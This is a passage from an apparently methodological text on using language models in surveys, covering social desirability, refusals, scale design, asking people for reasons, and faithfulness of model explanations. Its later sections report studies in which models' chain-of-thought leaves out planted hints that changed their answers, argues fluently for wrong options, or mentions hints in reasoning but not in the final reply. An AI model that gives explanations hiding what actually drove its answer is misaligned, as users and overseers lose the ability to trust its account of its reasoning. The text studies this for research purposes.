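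Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four such surveys to people and to eleven models. The surveys, each taken by about 500 people, covered flat-hunting, hiring, fair wages and how close respondents could imagine being to someone. In the flat-hunting survey, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower on a five-point scale than men who were not trans, while most of the models rated trans women higher. In hiring, people showed no clear preference between women and men, but the models mostly preferred women.

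The same models gave stereotyped answers to BBQ and continued sentences about African Americans with toxic text more often than sentences about European Americans, so Weeber and colleagues do not conclude that the models favour disadvantaged groups. They suspect that words such as "trans" in the vignettes trigger favourable responses that the models learned from training on human preferences. If they are right, vignettes reduce social desirability bias in people but not in models.

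The evidence for this explanation is mixed. It fits Llama 3.1 70B, which rated trans women 0.18 points lower before it was trained to follow instructions and 0.05 points higher afterwards. It doesn't fit Mistral 7B, which rated them 0.17 points higher before the training and 0.15 points higher after. The BBQ results are also less clear than the general conclusion suggests. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 100 means always choosing the stereotype, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B scored 32 for age but only 1.4 for gender identity. Weeber and colleagues did not look inside the models or train any themselves, and they present the role of training as a hypothesis.

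Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found different evidence of the same tendency when they varied how many items from a personality test a model received at once. With more items, models could infer that someone was assessing their personality, and their answers shifted towards the more desirable ends of the traits. This is another reason to run the camera item both alone and with the rest of the questionnaire.

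"Editing" may be the wrong word for what these models do. Dana had a 7 in mind before she said 6, but a model that returns a single number has no earlier answer to change. Training may have made some answers more likely when certain words appear. Whether or not this counts as editing, a researcher can test whether the model's rating depends on who is asking. For the camera item, the prompt could name the police as the survey's sponsor in half of the runs and a civil liberties group in the other half. It isn't obvious which answer is more respectable, since people value both safety and privacy, but a large difference between the two halves would show that the sponsor affects the rating.

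### Refusals

A model may also give no usable answer. It might decline to discuss the topic, reply that an AI has no opinions, set out both sides without choosing, pick "don't know", or write something that doesn't fit the format. These outcomes differ, but researchers often combine or discard them. Tjuatja and colleagues, for instance, repeated each question until the model gave a valid answer. GPT-4 so rarely gave one, probably because of OpenAI's safety restrictions, that they left it out.

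Discarding refusals can change the result considerably. If a model refuses the camera item in 60 of 100 runs and its answers average 8 in the other 40, a report of strong support would describe only those 40 runs. A forced choice hides the refusals completely, because the software blocks the words the model would have used to refuse.

Refusals also depend on the topic and the model. Rupprecht and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B failed to give a usable rating for 91% of questions about elections, even with the original wording. They suggest that restrictions on political content may be responsible. Qwen2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 refused more often when told that the research was important and that they had better not refuse. People in the factorial surveys, by contrast, left fewer than 1% of the vignettes without a valid rating.

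The meaning of a refusal depends on the model's role. When researchers ask for the model's own answer, "I don't have a view on this" may be the most accurate reply. When the model plays a persona, the same words usually mean that it has stopped playing the role, so recording them as the persona's "don't know" would be a mistake. In individual prediction, "she would say she doesn't know" is a forecast that may be right, while "I can't predict a person's views" is a missing answer.

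### The camera item with its answer options

The item now needs options with a label on every point, and a question that mentions both sides:

> The police in a city of half a million people run video cameras that record its main streets and squares day and night. The cameras do not use facial recognition. Do you support or oppose the police running these cameras?
>
> 1 Completely oppose / 2 Very strongly oppose / 3 Strongly oppose / 4 Moderately oppose / 5 Slightly oppose / 6 Slightly support / 7 Moderately support / 8 Strongly support / 9 Very strongly support / 10 Completely support
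>
> Don't know / Prefer not to answer

A shorter scale would probably give steadier answers from models. But researchers can merge neighbouring points on a longer scale afterwards, while they can't recover finer distinctions from a shorter one. The scale has no middle option, which avoids a midpoint that people and models may use differently. The drawback is that people who are evenly torn have to lean one way, although the items on reasons from the previous section can identify them. The item on blurred recordings and the one on facial recognition should use the same options.

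Ten labels are too many to remember over the telephone. If possible, people should read the item on a screen, which also means they don't have to say their answer aloud to an interviewer. Otherwise, the interviewer can first ask whether they support or oppose the cameras and then how strongly. In that case, the model should receive the same two questions.

Half of the people, and half of the model's runs, should see the list from 10 down to 1, with each number keeping its label. For the model, an extra set of runs should also reverse the numbering, so that 1 means "completely support". The researcher then converts each answer *x* from these extra runs to 11 − *x*. A model that always returns 7, regardless of the labels, will score 7 with the normal numbering and 4 with the reversed numbering. The average, 5.5, would look like a balanced opinion, so researchers should report the two results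 separately before averaging them.

They should also read each of the model's answers in at least two ways. The choice depends on the role:

| Role | Main reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | Forced choice, including "don't know" and "prefer not to answer" | Free text, classified by people |
| Persona answers for a group | Stated probabilities for every option | Forced choice, repeated many times |
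| Individual prediction | Forced choice | Stated probabilities for every option |

If the readings disagree, the researcher should report both. A model that chooses "moderately support" from the list but writes two balanced paragraphs without taking a side has not given a clear 7. For each set of runs, the researcher should also publish the number of refusals of each kind and keep the original replies so that others can check how they were classified.

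## Asking people for their reasons

Labels on the scale make it clearer what Dana's 7 means, but not why she chose it. Somebody else might choose 7 because he thought the item was about traffic cameras, remembered only one burglary, or had the same memories as Dana but weighed them differently. Asking them both for their reasons might reveal the difference.

A rating can also make people look more decided than they are. Zaller and Feldman cite the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who interviewed 28 people at length about equality. Her interviewees readily chose from fixed options, but when they could talk freely, they qualified their statements and took some of them back. One man could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

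### Four ways to ask

A probe is a question about how someone understood or answered an item. Researchers can ask an open probe before or after the rating. They can also ask people to think aloud while they answer, or to rate a fixed list of reasons like the one drafted earlier for the cameras.

| Format | Possible wording for the camera item | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | "Please say whatever goes through your mind as you work out your answer." | Too slow for most large surveys |
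| Probe before the rating | "Before you answer, what comes to mind when you think about the police running these cameras? And about a city without them?" | May change the rating |
| Probe after the rating | "What went through your mind as you were answering?" | People may defend the rating instead of recalling how they reached it |
| Fixed list | "Does it make you more or less favourable that the police can look back at the recordings?" | Suggests reasons that people had not thought of |

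Answers chosen from a fixed list of reasons are easy to compare and don't favour people who write fluently, but people may accept a reason simply because it is offered. In a web survey reported in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot sorted people's explanations of their views on the economy into categories and asked them to confirm its choice. They confirmed 96% of the chatbot's categories, whereas human coders agreed with only 67% in a sample of the replies. People know what they meant better than a coder does, which could explain part of the gap. Across the survey's questions, however, respondents rejected all the categories less than 5% of the time, while the coders did so 10% to 40% of the time.

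### The 1987 experiment

The 1987 American interviews that recorded the teacher's change of mind about government spending were also an experiment on when to ask for reasons. They were a pilot for the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and 360 in June. They randomly assigned people to be probed for their reasons either before or after each answer, and used the same kind of probe in both months.

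In the "after" group, people answered an item, and the interviewer then asked them "what ideas came to mind as you were answering that question". In the "before" group, the interviewer read the item aloud and asked people to discuss its parts before answering. For the item on job guarantees, they said what came to mind about the government making sure that everybody has a good standard of living, and then about letting people get ahead on their own. The interviewer then read the item again and took their answer.

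Coders recorded which side each remark favoured and assigned it to one of more than 140 subjects. The "after" group averaged 2.9 codable remarks per item, and the "before" group averaged 3.7.

Zaller and Feldman looked for three signs of ambivalence: remarks on opposite sides, comments such as "That's a tough question", and single remarks that acknowledged both sides. Over the two interviews, between 36% and 48% of the "after" group showed at least one sign, depending on the issue, compared with roughly 75% of the "before" group. The "before" group was asked more probes, which raised both sides of the issue, so people in it had more opportunities to mention opposing considerations. The difference therefore doesn't mean that thinking first made people ambivalent.

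Within a single interview, the correlation between the direction of people's remarks and their answer averaged about 0.70 in the "after" group and 0.40 in the "before" group. This difference may not mean that people report the real basis of an answer more accurately once they have given it.

Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to coding error. Two coders working on the same interviews disagreed in 10% to 15% of cases, and mistakes seem to have been more common in the "before" group. Coders can tell which side a remark favours more easily when somebody is defending an opinion than when she is explaining what a phrase means to her. Random coding mistakes weaken a correlation. If the answers themselves contain no error, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability of the coding.

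Coding error probably explains only part of the difference, however. It could reduce a correlation from 0.70 to 0.40 on its own only if the coding in the "before" group were about a third as reliable as in the "after" group, since (0.40/0.70)² is 0.33. Another likely cause is that people who have just given an answer tend to mention things that support it. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that the correlations alone do not prove that the reported thoughts produced the answers.

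### Whether explaining changes the rating

Since an average of more considerations should be steadier, Zaller and Feldman expected the "before" group's answers in May and June to agree more closely. The table shows the correlations between the two months for people with low and high political awareness:

| Issue | Low awareness, "after" | Low awareness, "before" | High awareness, "after" | High awareness, "before" |
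|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantees | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Government services | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Aid to black Americans | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The "before" group's answers were less stable in five of these six comparisons, and also in all three for people with middling awareness. But each correlation comes from only about 30 to 60 people, and the groups were not quite comparable because only the "after" group had an explicit option to say that they weren't interested in the issue. Among people with low awareness, 38% of the "after" group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of the "before" group. The people in the "after" group who did give an opinion probably had firmer ones, which would make that group's answers look more stable.

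One result is more credible because it goes against this bias. Among the most politically aware 40% of respondents, general views on welfare predicted answers about twice as strongly in the "before" group. Thinking first may have helped these people connect the items to their principles.

The lower stability among less aware people could still be partly real. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which explaining an attitude made people's reports of it less reliable predictors, especially among people who knew little about the subject. Wilson argues that people who look for reasons think of too many arguments and too few feelings. Dana might list the cost of cameras and the crime figures but leave out how much safer she feels on a station platform, because a feeling is harder to defend.

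Blumenau (2025) considered the 1987 test inadequate and ran a much larger one in the United Kingdom, reported in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* In January 2022, 3,010 people each answered questions on four of six issues, including the minimum wage and transgender rights. A random half first listed as many reasons as they could for their own view. In May and June, 2,545 of the 3,010 answered again in the same format.

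The people who wrote reasons typically spent 69 seconds on an issue before rating it, compared with 6 seconds for the others. Writing reasons made almost no difference to stability. The average correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.007 higher for people who gave reasons (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.049). Giving reasons didn't noticeably change how much people disagreed with one another, or move their answers to the left or right on average. It made answers to different issues slightly more consistent in this sample, but not in a second sample of 1,438 people.

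Blumenau contrasts two accounts of how reasons relate to attitudes. In the first, people build an attitude from reasons, so thinking of more reasons should change it. In the second, people react intuitively and look for reasons afterwards. The results fit the second account better, but Blumenau points out that people might instead average the same considerations every time, in which case writing them down would change their attitudes little.

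The prompt also asked people for reasons that supported their own view, whereas the "before" probes in 1987 raised both sides. Blumenau's result is therefore weaker evidence about probes that bring opposing considerations to mind. If such a probe reminded Dana of her petition, her lower rating would reflect more of what she believes, but it would differ from the rating she would have given in an ordinary survey.

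### Whether people know their own reasons

Even if a probe leaves the rating unchanged, the reasons people give for it may be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced them. In one, people who believed they had freely chosen to write an essay against their own opinion came to agree more with the essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along.

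Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer might, rather than by recalling how they made it. The explanation can still be right, especially if the real cause was noticeable and plausible. On this account, Dana would probably mention the stolen bicycle whether or not it affected her rating. She would be unlikely to mention that the interviewer had just asked about street crime, even if those questions reminded her of the bicycle.

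*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the review was selective, and that participants in Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

Later experiments on "choice blindness" tested explanations more directly, by asking people to explain answers they had not given. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave a paper questionnaire to 160 people in a park. Some of them rated a statement about whether governments should monitor email and internet traffic to combat crime and terrorism. After people had rated the statements, a hidden slip of paper came away and reversed the meaning of two statements, for example by changing "forbidden" to "permitted". The experimenters then asked people to read out their answers and explain them.

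Most participants (69%) missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. Participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen an end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experiment during a Swedish election campaign, in which people noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers.

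Arguing for a false answer may also make people believe it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that the reasons people invent for such answers can have lasting effects on their political attitudes. *Depolarizing American voters*, which describes a related experiment in the United States, suggests that people treat their recorded answers as evidence about themselves and infer their reasons from those answers.

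These experiments show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how somebody arrived at an answer. They do not show how often people invent reasons for answers they really gave, because the experimenters misled participants about their answers. People in the park also noticed nearly half of the reversals.

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon were more optimistic. In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), they argued that people can report the thoughts they are attending to during a task, or immediately afterwards, before the thoughts fade from short-term memory. Reports are less trustworthy when researchers ask people to explain why they did something, describe what they usually do, or remember a task from long ago. People also can't report steps they carry out automatically, so the civil liberties campaigner who retrieves a ready-made verdict may be able to report only the verdict.

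The 1987 "after" probe largely met these conditions because people were asked, immediately after answering, what had gone through their minds. The question "Why do you support these cameras?" is different because someone can answer it with a good argument that she thought of only after giving her rating.

### AI interviewers

Unlike a fixed probe, an AI interviewer can follow up on a vague reply. It is a chatbot that researchers instruct to ask further questions about what a person has just written. Barari and colleagues tested a chatbot that could ask only one follow-up per question, but its requests for more detail drew more specific and better explained answers to the opinion questions.

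Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested longer interviews and varied their position. In December 2024, they recruited 2,243 Americans and asked them about tariffs and about legal status for undocumented immigrants. They assigned people at random to one of five formats:

- ratings only
- ratings, each followed by "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
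- ratings, each followed by an AI interview
- AI interviews, each followed by a rating
- AI interviews only

People wrote more than twice as much in the AI interviews as in reply to the fixed question. They also gave an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. The median time for the whole survey rose from under 7 minutes with ratings only to 14.5 minutes when the interviews came first, but people were almost equally satisfied. The AI interviewer departed from its instructions in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once, and only a little over 60% of people then answered both.

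Support for legal status was 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale when people were interviewed before giving their rating, but ratings of tariffs did not clearly change.

To see what happens when people explain their ratings after giving them, the researchers asked for the same ratings again later in the survey. People who had an AI interview after their first rating were more likely to change it than people who gave only ratings, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. Their answers also moved further from the middle of the scale, by an average of 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. The shift on immigration is equivalent to about one person in sixteen moving one point towards an end of the scale.

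Austin and colleagues call this polarisation, but the effect is small and may not be specific to AI. The fixed "why" question produced shifts of 0.057 and 0.024 points in the same direction, although both could be due to chance. A possible explanation is that people who have committed to an answer think mainly of reasons for it. The experiment doesn't show whether interviewing people first avoids this problem, because those people gave no rating before the interview to compare with their later ones.

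### When to ask about the cameras

For most purposes, the open probe should come after the rating. It then can't influence the rating, and the rating remains comparable with those from surveys that don't ask for reasons. In an online survey, people should not be able to go back and change their answer once they have seen the probe. Barari and colleagues note that probes in web surveys slightly increase such changes. A suitable wording is:

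> What came to mind as you were answering the last question? Please include anything that pointed the other way.

The probe should come immediately after the rating, but explaining the first camera rating could influence the second. The order of these two items is already random, so the researcher can probe only whichever comes second. Both ratings will then come before any request for reasons, and about half of the people will explain their view of ordinary cameras and the rest their view of facial recognition. The fixed list of reasons should follow the open probe, so that people don't simply repeat reasons from the list.

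A probe before the rating is better if the researcher wants to know what people think after some reflection or to find as many of their considerations as possible. It should ask about both sides, as the example in the table does. The researcher shouldn't present the resulting ratings as what the public would say in an ordinary poll.

If the budget allows, the researcher should randomly assign people to get no open probe, a probe before the ratings, or a probe after them. In the first interview, the "no probe" and "after" groups give both ratings under the same conditions, so the researcher can combine their ratings and compare them with those of the "before" group. This comparison shows whether thinking about reasons changed the average or pushed answers towards the ends of the scale. If everybody gives the ratings again a few weeks later, without a probe beforehand, comparing the "no probe"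 and "after" groups shows whether explaining an answer had a lasting effect on it.

These comparisons require a large sample. Austin and colleagues had roughly 450 people in each group, and the effects of the fixed "why" question on extremity were still too small to distinguish from chance. A survey with 50 people per group could collect useful reasons, but it couldn't show that asking for them was harmless.

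## Asking language models for their reasons

Like Dana, a language model can give its reasons before or after the camera rating. If it writes three sentences about cameras and then a 7, those sentences were in the input when it computed the 7 and may have affected the rating. If it writes the 7 first, the explanation that follows cannot have produced the rating.

Whether a model gives its reasons before or after its answer doesn't determine how faithful they are, meaning how far they reflect what produced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning given before an answer may not have caused it, and that an explanation given afterwards can still be accurate.

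### Why the text is not a record of the stages

A language model's explanation can follow Tourangeau's stages even if the model didn't reach its answer that way, because people often explain their opinions in this form and the model was trained on their writing. For example, a model might write that the item is about police cameras without facial recognition (comprehension), that such cameras help to solve crimes but also film innocent people (retrieval), and that on balance it would choose 7 (judgment).

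Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues argue that such mismatches are likely because a network computes many things in parallel, while an explanation is a single sequence of sentences.

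In their account, a faithful explanation names all the factors that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, but it doesn't have to list every computation. If a model rated the cameras 7 mainly because it had answered 7 to the previous item, an explanation about crime would fail this standard, however sensible it sounded.

Asking for reasons can also change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), which reports an experiment on affordable housing, warns that a rationale can fit the final answer well even though asking for it changed that answer. The change isn't necessarily an improvement, since reasoning first did not consistently make simulated survey answers more accurate in the comparison of formats described earlier. Researchers should therefore ask for the rating alone in the main run, and for reasons before the rating in a separate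 run. Some models write out reasoning before every answer unless researchers switch this off, so researchers should record the setting and save any reasoning the developer makes available.

### Planting a cue

Researchers usually can't observe the true cause of an answer, so they often introduce one themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when B was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it.

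*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied a similar test to models trained to reason at length. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, which took 41,832 runs. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. This happened 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the hint:

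| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The hint about an earlier answer is the most relevant to questionnaires, because a model that receives all the items in one conversation can see its earlier answers. These results suggest that if those answers influence its camera rating, the model will often leave them out of its reasoning.

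The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between hints. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the earlier figure, and attributed the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The measured rate also depended on how the reasoning was classified. For Qwen3.5-27B, one method gave 68.3% and another 98.9%.

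A researcher who saves only a model's final reply would miss most mentions of the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned it in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be accurate about everything else, which they call incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. In three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning failed the hint test, but much of it passed other tests of whether it mattered to the answer. They also had the models reason about each question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the two Llama models. When the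 hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option, further attempts did little to raise that chance.

The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help a survey researcher much. A researcher who wants to know why a model answered 7 will normally read only one explanation, which may omit the real cause even if another of 16 might have mentioned it.

A researcher can adapt the test to the camera item by stating in the prompt, for half of the runs, that most experts on policing chose 8. If the ratings move towards 8 while the explanations discuss only crime and privacy, the explanations have left out at least one cause. Even if the explanations mention the experts, the other reasons they give may not have affected the ratings. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without a planted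 cue.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues gave a large model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They cut each sample after every sentence and asked for an answer based on what remained. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time in three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time in a set of algebra problems. The question sets ranked similarly when the researchers inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

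The likely explanation is that the model didn't need to reason about the science questions. It got 82% to 96% of them right without any reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work that also suggests reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Rating police cameras doesn't require calculation, so the camera item may be more like the science questions. A researcher can check by cutting off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asking for the rating. If the model answers 7 at every cut, including the one that removes all the reasoning, the written reasoning had little effect on the rating.

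Barez and colleagues note that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer may be a reaction to strange text. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the original reasoning, because a network may have several routes to the same answer. For example, deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of the square root of 144 doesn't stop a model from answering 12.

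*RFEval* (2026) adds a useful check on whether the reasoning and the answer take the same side. If a model lists mostly objections to cameras and then answers 8, in favor of them, the mismatch reveals a problem without anyone having to edit the reasoning. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model can write reasons to support any number.

### Whether an explanation predicts other answers

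Another approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair might describe patients who differ only in age. Other language models saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, both with and without its explanation. If *A*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

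*G* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 0.25, because the explanations remove a quarter of the errors. The measured gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decided, although most of the errors remained.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Nothing in its first answer suggested that gender mattered.

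### Whether models can report on their own states

A model's explanation of its answer could help predict its behaviour simply because it is a good guess. Mayne and colleagues tested this by having other models explain the same answers. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. They take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

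Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They trained one version of each model on data about itself and another on the same kind of data about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The result doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues, because both models are small and predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from writing an explanation. It does show that a model can learn to describe itself fairly well without introspection.

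Other researchers change a model's internal activity directly and ask whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes. The model must also have registered that state internally before describing it, and must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. An accurate statement such as "I am a language model" doesn't qualify, because the model could have learned it in training.

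In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that some apparent successes fall short of introspection. In one test, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In another, models asked to detect tampering with their internal states couldn't reliably distinguish it from a change to the input, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

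A state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) induced an internal state associated with pain in language models. The state changed their behaviour, and with training they could learn to name it perfectly. But without that training, they reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control conditions.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. The camera item poses a further problem because nobody has identified an internal state that amounts to supporting cameras. If a model reports that it feels strongly about cameras, a researcher can compare the report only with the model's other answers.

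### Free text from people and from models

A model's explanations might resemble what people would write even if they don't reveal how the model reached its answer. Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025), researchers at the American survey organisation NORC, tested this in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*. They compared answers to "In your own words, what does AI mean to you?" from about 1,000 members of NORC's panel with those from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

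The models' answers were about as easy to read as people's but differed greatly in length and variety of vocabulary. One typical model answer was a paragraph that defined AI, listed what it can do and predicted that it would transform industries. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 of the human answers. After that, its answers, one of which was the single word "hype", were much closer to people's in length and vocabulary.

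*LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents* (Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NORC study, asked 1,024 panel members which problems the government should work on. The answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were harder to read on average than the panel members' answers, which varied much more in difficulty.

These measures describe style, and they partly overlap. Both studies measured vocabulary with the corrected type–token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the square root of twice the total number of words. The one-word answer "hype" scores 0.7, while an 80-word paragraph with 60 different words scores 4.7. Longer answers therefore tend to score higher, so the difference in length probably explains some of the difference in vocabulary. The measures also don't show whether the models expressed the same range of opinions as people. All of the models are now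 old, so a researcher would have to repeat the comparison with current ones.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* that researchers who use models to simulate public opinion should rely much more on free text. Of 53 simulation studies they examined, only 11 included any free text and only four relied mainly on it. They argue that fixed options force opinions into the researcher's categories, while free text can reveal unexpected topics, minority views and the reasoning behind an answer. A free-text answer may also show that a model has misunderstood the question.

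This last benefit seems real even when the text isn't faithful. The claim about minority views is more doubtful. In the study of conflicting considerations described earlier, models generated only claims in favour of video surveillance, for every demographic group. Removing the answer options doesn't create opinions that a model would not otherwise express. This uniformity can also be hard to notice in fluent paragraphs, because ten differently worded answers may all make the same two points.

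Ma and colleagues also suggest using a model's justification to check whether it has captured a persona, for example whether a conservative persona cites economic priorities when doubting climate change. But a model that was only repeating a stereotype would easily pass that check. They acknowledge that few surveys contain suitable human answers for comparison and that standard measures of text similarity are inadequate for scoring opinions.

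For the camera questionnaire, the same coders should classify explanations from people and models without being told which are which, though the writing style may sometimes reveal the source. They should count how many different reasons each group gives and how often each reason appears, because these counts are more informative than whether a single explanation sounds human.

### Removing the decisive reason

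A questionnaire can test the reasons respondents give. The respondent names the reason that mattered most, a later item removes it, and the rating should change accordingly. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a version for language models. A researcher changes the factor described as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

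After both camera ratings and the open probe, the questionnaire can ask:

> Which one of these mattered most to your answer about the cameras without facial recognition?
>
> - The recordings help the police to solve crimes.
> - The cameras make people feel safer at night.
> - The cameras record everyone who passes.
> - The cameras cost money to run.
> - Something else
> - Nothing in particular

If the respondent chooses the first reason, the follow-up is:

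> Suppose the recordings turned out not to help the police solve any crimes. On the same scale from 1 to 10, would you then support or oppose the police running these cameras?

The follow-up should remove only the reason that the respondent named, so the earlier item about blurred recordings is less suitable here. Blurring would make the recordings useless for solving crimes, but it would also weaken the objection that the cameras record everyone who passes.

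Any change to the question might lower the rating, so a fall has to be compared with the effect of an irrelevant change. Rastogi (2026) shows why in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Small models chose between short profiles and said what was missing from one they had rejected, such as the date of a film director's death. Rastogi then added either a sentence with that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and asked again.

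In one set of 387 cases, the missing fact moved the choice to the edited profile more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). Two other sets, of 314 and 563 cases, showed no clear difference. In the larger set, an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had named than in one it hadn't mentioned. Without that comparison, a researcher might have mistaken some of the effect of editing a profile for evidence that the stated reason was true.

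The camera questionnaire therefore needs two more follow-ups. One removes a reason the respondent did not choose, by asking them to suppose that the cameras make no difference to how safe people feel at night. The other makes an irrelevant change, such as painting the camera poles grey instead of green. The three follow-ups should appear in random order.

The numbers in the table are invented, and those for the two hypothetical models are averages over 50 runs. Dana and both models name solving crimes as the decisive reason.

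| Respondent | Original rating | No help in solving crimes | No effect on feeling safe | Poles repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Model A | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Model B | 7.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

Dana and Model A pass because their ratings fall when the cameras no longer help to solve crimes and hardly change otherwise. Model B's rating falls just as much when the other reason is removed as when the one it named is removed, so its choice of a decisive reason doesn't show which of the two matters more.

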